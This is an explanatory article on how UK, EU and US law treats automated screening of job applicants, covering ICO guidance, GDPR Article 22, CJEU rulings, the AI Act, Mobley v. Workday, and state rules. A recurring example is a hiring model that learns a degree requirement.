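| 22D | Lets the government make more detailed regulations, for example on what counts as meaningful human involvement |

The old article generally prohibited significant automated decisions, with a few exceptions, while the new ones generally permit them if the organisation provides the safeguards. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* quotes the ICO as saying that the law has moved to "a right of challenge with safeguards". The draft guidance counts recruitment without meaningful human involvement as a significant decision. A degree is not sensitive data under Article 22B, but a whole CV may mention a disability or trade union membership, and an employer whose tool reads it might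 then need the applicant's explicit consent.

Article 22C requires the employer to tell applicants about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention, and contest the result. Hogan Lovells distinguish this intervention, which comes after an automated decision, from involvement, which comes before the decision and prevents it from being solely automated. If a recruiter reads a file after the rejection email has gone out, that does not count as involvement, but the recruiter can still intervene.

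Suppose the best non-graduate in the invented example, who scored −0.5, uses these rights. Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* quotes the draft guidance as requiring information about "the specific aspects of their case that influenced" the decision. The employer would therefore have to explain that the missing degree kept the score below the threshold. A general notice that it uses software to assess candidates would not be enough. The applicant could point to five years of experience and full marks on the skills test, and a reviewer could then arrange an interview.

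This is an override, and it helps only people who ask for one. If 5% of 400 rejected non-graduates ask for a review and half of those requests succeed, 10 people get interviews and 390 do not.

Applicants could still discover the rule by comparing their explanations. If 20 letters all gave a missing degree as the reason, that would be good evidence of how the tool worked. But this relies on the employer knowing the real reason. A language model's own explanation isn't reliable enough, so someone would have to run a swap test on each applicant's CV.

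Many applicants probably don't get even this much yet. The ICO found that employers seemed to have too few safeguards and needed to inform candidates better about automated decisions.

### A typed question and a learned score

The ICO's recruitment examples include an employer that asks every applicant whether they have a required qualification. A person writes the question and sets the required answer in advance. The software rejects everyone who answers "no" and passes everyone else to a review team. According to the ICO, this is not an automated decision, because the tool only carries out an action a person had already chosen for a yes-or-no answer.

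The ICO treats rejections as automated when a tool scores applications and rejects everyone below a pass mark. It also treats some rejections above the pass mark as automated. If a manager interviews the highest scorers and rejects the others without considering each application, the tool has in effect decided whom to reject.

A non-graduate with the same CV could get the same rejection email because of either a typed question or the invented model. The applicant has the rights in Article 22C only if the model caused the rejection.

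It makes sense to treat written and learned rules differently. Somebody at the company chose the written rule and can be asked to defend it. Applicants can see the question, so they know why they failed. With a learned rule, possibly nobody at the company knows it exists, so an explanation and a second look matter much more.

But the distinction is hard to apply consistently. The ICO says that people who configure a scoring model act too early to be involved in its decisions, yet someone who writes a screening question also acts before anyone applies. The draft guidance avoids a contradiction by treating the rule that person writes as their own decision. It compares the rule to a business's choice of which payment cards to accept, which a machine then applies, whereas a scoring tool evaluates people.

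This works for clear cases. It is less convincing for the invented formula, which is as fixed as a question about a degree and has the same effect on every non-graduate. Having a recruiter choose the weights by hand wouldn't help, because the ICO treats fit scores as profiling even then. The problem is clearer with the small decision tree described earlier, whose first question is whether the applicant has a degree. An employer could put that question on its application form, reject the same non-graduates, and no longer owe them any of the Article 22C safeguards.

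An employer that discovers its filter has learned a degree rule therefore has an incentive to write the rule down instead of removing it. An employer that replaces its degree question with a model that scores skills takes on new duties, even if the change lets many more non-graduates through. Writing the rule down at least makes it visible, which helps anyone who wants to challenge it.

Human review can also be worthwhile when the rule is simple. Mr Homer would have had to answer "no" if asked whether he had a law degree, although his employer accepted that he had exceptional experience. Other applicants might be unsure whether an overseas qualification counts, or be due to finish their degree next month. A person could resolve such cases quickly. A flexible requirement can bring more legal duties than a strict one, because if the employer asks for "a degree or equivalent experience" and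 has the tool judge what is equivalent, the tool is evaluating people and the safeguards apply.

Discrimination law covers both kinds of rule, and an employer may have to justify either, as in *Homer*. A learned rule is harder for a claimant to prove, because they must first work out what it is. It may also be harder for the employer to justify, since nobody chose it for a reason. The general duties in data protection law, such as using people's information fairly, apply to both kinds.

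### GDPR Article 22 and decisions based on someone else's score

The EU has kept the stricter approach. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Consent is a weak basis in recruitment because an applicant who wants the job can hardly refuse. The contract exception is more useful to employers. European regulators' 2018 guidelines give the example of a company that receives tens of thousands of applications and can't practically find suitable candidates without automated sifting.

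An employer that relies on consent or the contract exception must let applicants obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. According to European guidance that the ICO quotes, the reviewer needs "the appropriate authority and capability to change the decision". This refers to the decision about one person, and neither the guidance nor Article 22 requires the reviewer to have any power over the model.

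In October 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, reported that the Dutch regulator had fined Uber almost €825 million for unlawful automated decision-making. Complaints from 171 French drivers led to the investigation. According to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, between 2018 and 2022 Uber's software automatically suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer reviews, and permanently removed some whose reviews stayed low. Uber has stopped the violations and has appealed against the fine.

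The EDPB doesn't say whether the software removed drivers whose rating fell below a fixed number that a person had chosen. If the software worked that way, at least one EU regulator treats some preset rules as automated decisions, and EU employers couldn't safely assume that the ICO's exception for typed questions applies to them.

The EU's Court of Justice dealt with another common defence in December 2023, in a case where SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, it explained its method in general terms but kept the weights secret.

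The Court ruled that the agency makes an automated decision when it produces the score, if the lender "draws strongly" on that score to decide whether to grant the loan. Otherwise there would be a gap in the law. The agency would owe no explanation because it had not made the decision, and the lender could not give one because it didn't know how the agency had calculated the score.

A rejected job applicant can face the same problem when an employer uses a supplier's scores. The SCHUFA ruling weakens the argument that a score is only advice because someone at the employer makes the final decision. But the ruling may not fully apply to hiring software, because SCHUFA calculated scores for its own business, whereas a hiring-software company often processes applications on the employer's instructions. In that case, the employer usually remains responsible for answering the applicant.

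The Court also didn't specify how closely a company has to follow a score. In the German case, a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. The ICO's manager, who rejects the red candidates after a glance, follows the scores about that closely, but the HR professionals in the JRC experiment, who often ignored the tool's grades, probably don't. UK courts don't have to follow EU rulings made since the end of 2020, but they can take them into account.

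### What an explanation has to contain

In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on how much a company has to explain. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her not creditworthy enough. She wanted to know how the agency reached this result.

The Court decided that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because she would not be able to understand it. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

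This is essentially a swap test for one person. The best non-graduate in the invented example would learn that a degree would have raised their score from −0.5 to 2.0 and led to an interview. But an explanation can be true and still mislead, depending on which change the employer describes. An applicant with no degree, two years of experience and one test point scores −2.1. The employer could truthfully say that three more years of experience would have added 0.6 points, but no amount of experience would have got a non-graduate through. An explanation that covers only changes that would have altered the result would have to mention the degree.

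A supplier can't refuse to give an explanation just by calling its model a trade secret. If the explanation might reveal a trade secret, the supplier must give the information to the regulator or the court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person can see. The ruling could force a supplier to disclose a rule that its customers have never been able to examine.

The GDPR requires this explanation only for solely automated decisions, so an employer whose recruiters genuinely consider every application doesn't have to give it, even if the tool's score influenced their decisions.

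### The AI Act's duties

Under the AI Act, tools that filter job applications or evaluate candidates are high-risk. The Act divides the duties between the provider, which supplies the tool, and the deployer, here the employer. It also covers providers based outside the EU if they put a system on the EU market, as the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

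| Article | Who has the duty | What they have to do | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Provider | Design the tool so that people can understand, override and stop it | One result, or all results if someone stops the tool |
| 26 | Deployer | Assign capable overseers, monitor the tool, and suspend it and report if it may present a risk | Whether the employer uses the criteria |
| 20 | Provider | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall a tool that breaks the Act's requirements | The criteria themselves |
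| 86 | Deployer | Explain the tool's role and the main elements of a decision to the person affected | What one person knows |

Article 14 is more specific than the UK test about what overseers should be able to do: notice unexpected results, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. The provider also has to help them stay aware of automation bias. Awareness alone may do little, since the generic AI in the JRC experiment influenced whom professionals hired despite a warning.

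Article 14 doesn't require that an overseer be able to edit the tool's criteria. For changes to the criteria, the Act relies on duties it places on employers and providers. If a recruiter notices that a tool rejects every non-graduate, and that this excludes far more applicants from one ethnic group than from others, the employer must tell the provider and the authorities and stop using the tool, under Article 26. If the tool doesn't meet the Act's requirements, the provider must fix it or take it out of use, under Article 20. A correction by the provider could help applicants at every employer that uses the same model.

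The chain only works if somebody notices the pattern. The duty to suspend also applies only when there is a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Excluding people from one ethnic group could easily qualify, but a preference for graduates that affected all protected groups equally might not. Providers must examine their training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, but this duty might not cover such a preference either. A tool could therefore comply with the Act and still reject good applicants who lack degrees.

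Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, an employer that substantially modifies a high-risk hiring tool becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties, including technical documentation and a formal assessment of whether the system complies. Changing a setting that the provider planned for shouldn't have this effect, but retraining the model on other data might. Employers may therefore prefer to complain to the supplier and wait for a fix.

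A degree question that someone has typed in may fall outside the Act, because the Act's introductory text excludes software that only carries out rules defined by people. This exclusion resembles the ICO's distinction and creates the same incentive to write a rule down instead of removing it.

Article 86 fills part of the gap left by the Dun & Bradstreet ruling. It covers decisions based on a high-risk tool's output, even if a person was meaningfully involved. The applicant must believe that the decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, and the right to an explanation applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. Someone rejected by a recruiter who had seen the tool's score could therefore ask what part the score played. The answer might reveal a degree rule, but the employer would not have to change it.

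### When the AI Act's rules apply

The duties for recruitment tools were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect that July, postponed them until 2 December 2027 because the technical standards and the national bodies needed to enforce them were late. The postponed rules include Articles 14, 20, 25 and 26.

It is less clear whether the right to an explanation in Article 86 already applies. The amendment didn't postpone Article 86, which is in a different part of the Act. But the article only covers tools that count as high-risk, and the provision that classifies them won't apply until December 2027. An applicant who asked for an explanation today could expect the employer to argue that the right can't be used yet.

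The Act will cover tools already on the market before December 2027 only if their design changes significantly after that date, although providers and deployers of tools intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private employer could therefore keep using an old tool indefinitely without the Act covering it. If removing a learned degree rule counted as a significant change, a supplier that fixed its model would come under the Act, while one that left the rule alone would not. Whether it counted would probably depend on how much of the model the supplier had to rebuild.

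The amended Act already allows deployers as well as providers to use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias if other data won't do. They have to protect the data strictly and delete it afterwards. An employer may need this permission to find out whether a degree rule excludes more people from one ethnic group, but not to compare graduates with non-graduates. The Act makes clear that the permission doesn't oblige deployers to look for bias.

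### Which duties reach the criteria

Each applicant can use the rights to an explanation, to human intervention and to contest a decision only for their own result. Regulators can enforce these rights on a much larger scale. The EDPB announced in November 2026 that its joint enforcement action for 2027 will examine automated tools for screening candidates, concentrating on Article 22 and the related right of access. But an employer could comply with Article 22 by having someone properly consider each rejection, while leaving the degree rule unchanged.

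One duty in data protection law concerns the system as a whole. Before an organisation uses software to make significant decisions about people, it must assess the risks in a data protection impact assessment. As part of this, an employer could run swap tests and compare selection rates before anyone applies. The ICO reported serious weaknesses in how employers assessed these risks, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*. The ICO also wants more employers to monitor their tools for bias, which could reveal a rule that the first assessment missed.

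Discrimination law can change the criteria themselves, because an employer that can't justify a rule has to stop applying it to the whole disadvantaged group. But somebody first has to show that the rule harms a protected group. The AI Act requires providers to correct their tools even if nobody brings a claim, though this duty won't help anyone before December 2027.

The UK has no equivalent duty on the companies that build the tools. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published in September by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, called the law in this area "patchy and confused". It criticised how easily developers can pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, since those organisations often have fewer resources and are less able to spot the risks. The committee wants a dedicated AI Bill, a new regulator, and a rule that responsibility lies with whoever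 is best able to prevent the harm. When a model has learned a degree rule, the responsible party would usually be the supplier, because few employers can retrain the model they use.

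## Mobley v. Workday: who can change a vendor's criteria

Employers that buy screening software usually can't edit its model. In the US, *Mobley v. Workday* is testing whether the supplier can be legally responsible for the people its software turns away. Workday sells employers software for managing staff and hiring, and job applicants allege that its tools discriminate by race, age, sex and disability. The case began in February 2023, and nobody has yet proved what the tools learned or that they caused any particular rejection.

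### A hundred rejections

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. The Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) describes his allegation that since 2017 he had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's platform and was rejected every time. He also alleges that one job, at Hewlett Packard, required the same qualifications as the work he was already doing there as a contractor, and that he applied for another, at Unum, at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50 a.m.

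Mobley's CV named Morehouse, a historically Black college, and gave his graduation year, 1995. Judge Rita Lin accepted that a tool could plausibly have inferred his race and age from details like these. Mobley has a degree, so his complaint is not about a rule against non-graduates.

A long run of rejections is weaker evidence than it looks. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' claim that employers using Workday received more than 356 million applications and made more than 27 million offers in 2024, or about one offer for every 13 applications. If each application had a one-in-13 chance, about one person in 3,000 would fail 100 times in a row. But according to Workday, Mobley testified that he had records or memories of only 20 such jobs, and about one person in five would fail 20 times in a row. Real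 applicants' chances vary a lot, so these estimates are rough. Even a very unlikely run couldn't show whether software or a recruiter had rejected him.

### When a software supplier counts as an employer

US discrimination law applies to employers, which it defines to include their agents. Workday argued that it only sold software. In July 2024 Judge Lin ruled that Mobley's case could continue, because he had plausibly alleged that employers delegated part of their hiring to Workday's tools. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true, so she made no finding about how the tools work.

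Lin contrasted Workday with the maker of a spreadsheet. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and discards everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because its product takes no part in choosing. Mobley alleged that Workday's tools did more than apply employers' criteria "in a rote way", by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

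Under this reasoning, a supplier would not be liable as an agent for a degree question that an employer typed in. It could be liable for a degree rule that its model had learned, if the rule put a protected group at a disadvantage. The ICO makes a similar distinction between typed questions and scores, but uses it to determine whether an applicant gets certain safeguards, while in *Mobley* the distinction determines whether the applicant can sue the supplier.

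At the hearing, Lin asked about a supplier that secretly builds in a filter against graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer agreed that an employer would have to know about the filter to be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin concluded that without agent liability, nobody would be liable for that discrimination. A degree requirement that a model has learned leaves a similar gap in liability, except that the supplier may not know about the requirement either.

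Lin dismissed the claim that Workday was an employment agency, since Mobley had found the jobs himself. She also dismissed the intentional discrimination claims, because knowing that a tool has unequal effects is not the same as intending them. She let the disparate impact claims, which don't require intent, go ahead.

### What Workday says its tools do

In a 2025 court brief, Workday compared its recruiting product to Microsoft Word. Every customer buys the same software, then decides which features to use. Employers write the job adverts, choose what applicants must submit and decide whom to hire. They can read every application, whatever the software reports about it.

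One optional feature, Candidate Skills Match, uses AI to extract skills from the job advert and the application, then rates the match with labels such as "strong", "good", "fair" and "low". Employers can also set up automatic rejections, for example of anyone unwilling to relocate. Workday says these use no AI and only carry out the employer's settings. A rejection email sent at 1:50 a.m. could therefore be triggered by an employer's question about a degree just as easily as by an AI model.

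Workday added two more features when it bought HiredScore in 2024, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. Spotlight helps recruiters review candidates, and Fetch suggests people for open jobs.

The two sides disagree about where any bias would come from. The plaintiffs allege that Workday trains its AI on employers' existing workforces. BIN 1230 reports that Workday disputes this. Mobley also alleged that Workday's tools use pymetrics. Workday says they don't, although customers can connect outside tests to its platform. The pymetrics results described earlier are therefore not evidence about Workday's own tools.

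Workday is right that its customers have a lot of control, but they can't always correct a feature they can switch off. An employer can stop using Candidate Skills Match, but it can't make the model count five years of programming as equivalent to a computer science degree unless Workday provides a setting for that. The criteria can also come from both companies. If an advert mentions a degree and the tool gives non-graduates a "low" label, the employer supplied the requirement and Workday's model determined how much it affected the label.

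### From one applicant to more than 15,000

The Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) allowed Mobley to invite other people to join his age claim, which they must do by opting in. The invitation covered applicants aged 40 and over who had applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and been "denied employment recommendations". To qualify, a person must have had their application processed by Workday's AI without being recommended, and either the employer saw that result or the software rejected them automatically. Lin suggested that a "low" label could count. People whom the software screened only on the employer's criteria do not qualify.

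Workday objected that the applicants were too different from each other. The four people who had already joined Mobley all admitted applying for some jobs they weren't qualified for, and three had received interviews or a job through Workday. Lin replied that the applicants all shared the question of whether the AI put older applicants at a disadvantage. To ask for a change in the practice, they needed to show only that they had been denied an equal chance to compete, not that they would have got the job.

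Workday estimated in its brief that employers using its platform had rejected about 1.1 billion applications by any method, not only by AI. Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, instead reports that Workday's tools were used to reject that many. This has led to some confusion about the possible size of the case.

Early in 2026, Lin ruled that federal age discrimination law protects job applicants as well as employees, HR Dive reports. On 22 June she refused to dismiss several further claims, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. Claims by people who live outside California can proceed under the state's discrimination law because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. Workday can be directly liable under that law for its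 own part in hiring, whether or not its customers are liable.

Lin also allowed a disability claim by Jill Hughes, who has asthma and survived cancer. Hughes alleges that hiring tools can infer illness from signs such as medical leave, much as an internship can stand in for a degree. Lin rejected a new claim of bias against Asian American applicants, but only because the plaintiffs had added it without permission.

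On 14 September the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify a class action, which could cover people who had not individually joined. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked her to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined by then. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of them. Lin is due to hear both motions on 9 March 2027, to decide whether people can sue together rather than whether the tools discriminate.

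### Who could find and remove a degree rule

Suppose a retailer suspects that its supplier's matching tool gives low scores to people without degrees. The retailer, the supplier and the applicants each have part of what they would need to correct it:

| | What they can see | What they can change | What they can demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | Its own applicants and their scores | The advert, the screening questions, and whether to use the tool | Whatever its contract allows |
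| Supplier | The model, and results across customers if it has permission to look | The model, for every customer that uses it | Customers' consent to study their data |
| Applicant | A rejection, or no reply | Their own application | Evidence, through a lawsuit, and sometimes an explanation |

The retailer could start by scoring the same applications against two versions of the advert, one of which doesn't mention a degree. If non-graduates score higher without the requirement, the retailer can solve at least part of the problem itself. If adding a degree to a CV still raises its score when the advert doesn't mention one, the preference probably comes from the model. The retailer can then complain to the supplier or switch the tool off, though switching it off protects only the retailer's own applicants.

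A vendor can detect patterns that a single employer has too little data to detect. Suppose a tool gives a low score to 30% of graduates and 45% of equally skilled non-graduates. An employer with 20 applicants in each group would expect 6 low scores among the graduates and 9 among the non-graduates. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in that direction, about one time in five. A vendor with 20,000 applicants in each group would expect about 6,000 and 9,000 low scores, a gap that chance could not plausibly explain.

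Workday hosts applicants' personal data but says its contracts prohibit it from looking at that data. It told the court that it can see which customers have turned on AI features. With a customer's consent, it can also look up the score that Candidate Skills Match gave an applicant. These limits protect applicants' privacy, but they also make it harder for Workday, the only company that can repair the model, to find out when something is wrong with it.

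Applicants can do the least. Hundreds of them could compare their results and still not know which employers had turned the tool on.

### What the lawsuit has forced into the open

A lawsuit lets applicants demand evidence from both companies, though they don't always get it. Maatman and colleagues describe how Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled on several of the plaintiffs' requests in May 2026. She denied their request for the data from Workday's own bias tests because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the tests to give legal advice, which made them confidential. Workday had mentioned its testing in a public fact sheet, but she decided this didn't oblige it to reveal the results.

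The next month, after Lin's ruling, Workday said, "We rigorously test our products," in a statement quoted by Sellers. That may be true, but applicants can't check what the tests found. Maatman and colleagues advise other companies to have lawyers direct their bias tests so that the results stay confidential. Employers who want to see a supplier's results should therefore negotiate for access before buying. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* recommends that employers review their audit rights, the supplier's warranties and who pays if a claim succeeds.

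The plaintiffs also asked Workday for its customers' applicant data. Beeler denied this request too, because Workday had no legal right to obtain the data on demand. The plaintiffs had already sent formal demands to some of the customers, some of whom told them to ask Workday. Beeler encouraged everyone to work it out together.

She did order Workday to hand over reports about its own workforce, because it uses the same AI tools to hire its staff. The reports may help show what Workday knew about possible disparities, but not which applicants its software rejected.

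The evidence the plaintiffs did get has gaps. According to Bot Mutiny, Workday says the data contain no ages, so the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections. Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same results, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had turned on one of the disputed features and at nearly 500 that had not.

This comparison weakens any argument that relies on rejections alone, but it doesn't show that the tools treat older applicants fairly. Most applications fail at both groups of employers. If a tool cut older applicants' success rate from 8% to 5%, nearly all of them would report rejection or silence either way. A proper test would compare older and younger applicants' success rates for similar jobs at both groups of employers.

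If the plaintiffs win, the effect on Workday's criteria will depend on the remedy. Compensation would go to people the tools had already harmed and could leave the model unchanged. The plaintiffs are also asking for an order to stop the alleged discrimination, which could require Workday to change its criteria for every customer.

### State rules on automated hiring

California has two sets of rules that affect this division of control. One set, the Civil Rights Council's employment regulations, took effect on 1 October 2025 and applies the state's discrimination law to automated decision systems. Under these regulations, a company that screens applicants for an employer can count as the employer's agent. Employers must keep records from these systems for four years, which gives an applicant a better chance of working out what a tool did. Bias testing, or the lack of it, can be used as evidence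 in a discrimination case, so a company that wants to use its tests as a defence may find it hard to keep the results secret.

California's privacy regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses that already use automated technology for hiring have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the rules on such decisions. The rules apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. For a person's involvement to take a decision outside them, that person must:

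- know how to interpret and use the tool's output;
- review the output and any other relevant information;
- have the authority to make or change the decision.

This is close to the ICO's test, and a recruiter who rejects low scorers without reading their applications would probably fail both tests. Where the rules apply, the employer must tell applicants about the technology in advance and, if they ask, explain its logic and the result. Applicants can sometimes opt out, but employers don't have to offer this for hiring tools that only assess ability to do the job, work as intended and don't unlawfully discriminate.

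Colorado's 2024 AI law would have gone further by requiring both developers and employers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk systems. It would also have let rejected applicants appeal to a person where feasible. Legislators postponed the start from 1 February to 30 June 2026 to allow time for changes. Both the text and the start date may have changed since then, so employers can't rely on the 2024 version without checking what now applies.

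Other places put most of the responsibility on employers. Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims since 1 October 2026, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law that requires a yearly independent bias audit of automated hiring tools, with penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day. These audits compare results by sex, race and ethnicity but don't have to cover age, disability or education, so a tool could pass one while rejecting every applicant without a degree.
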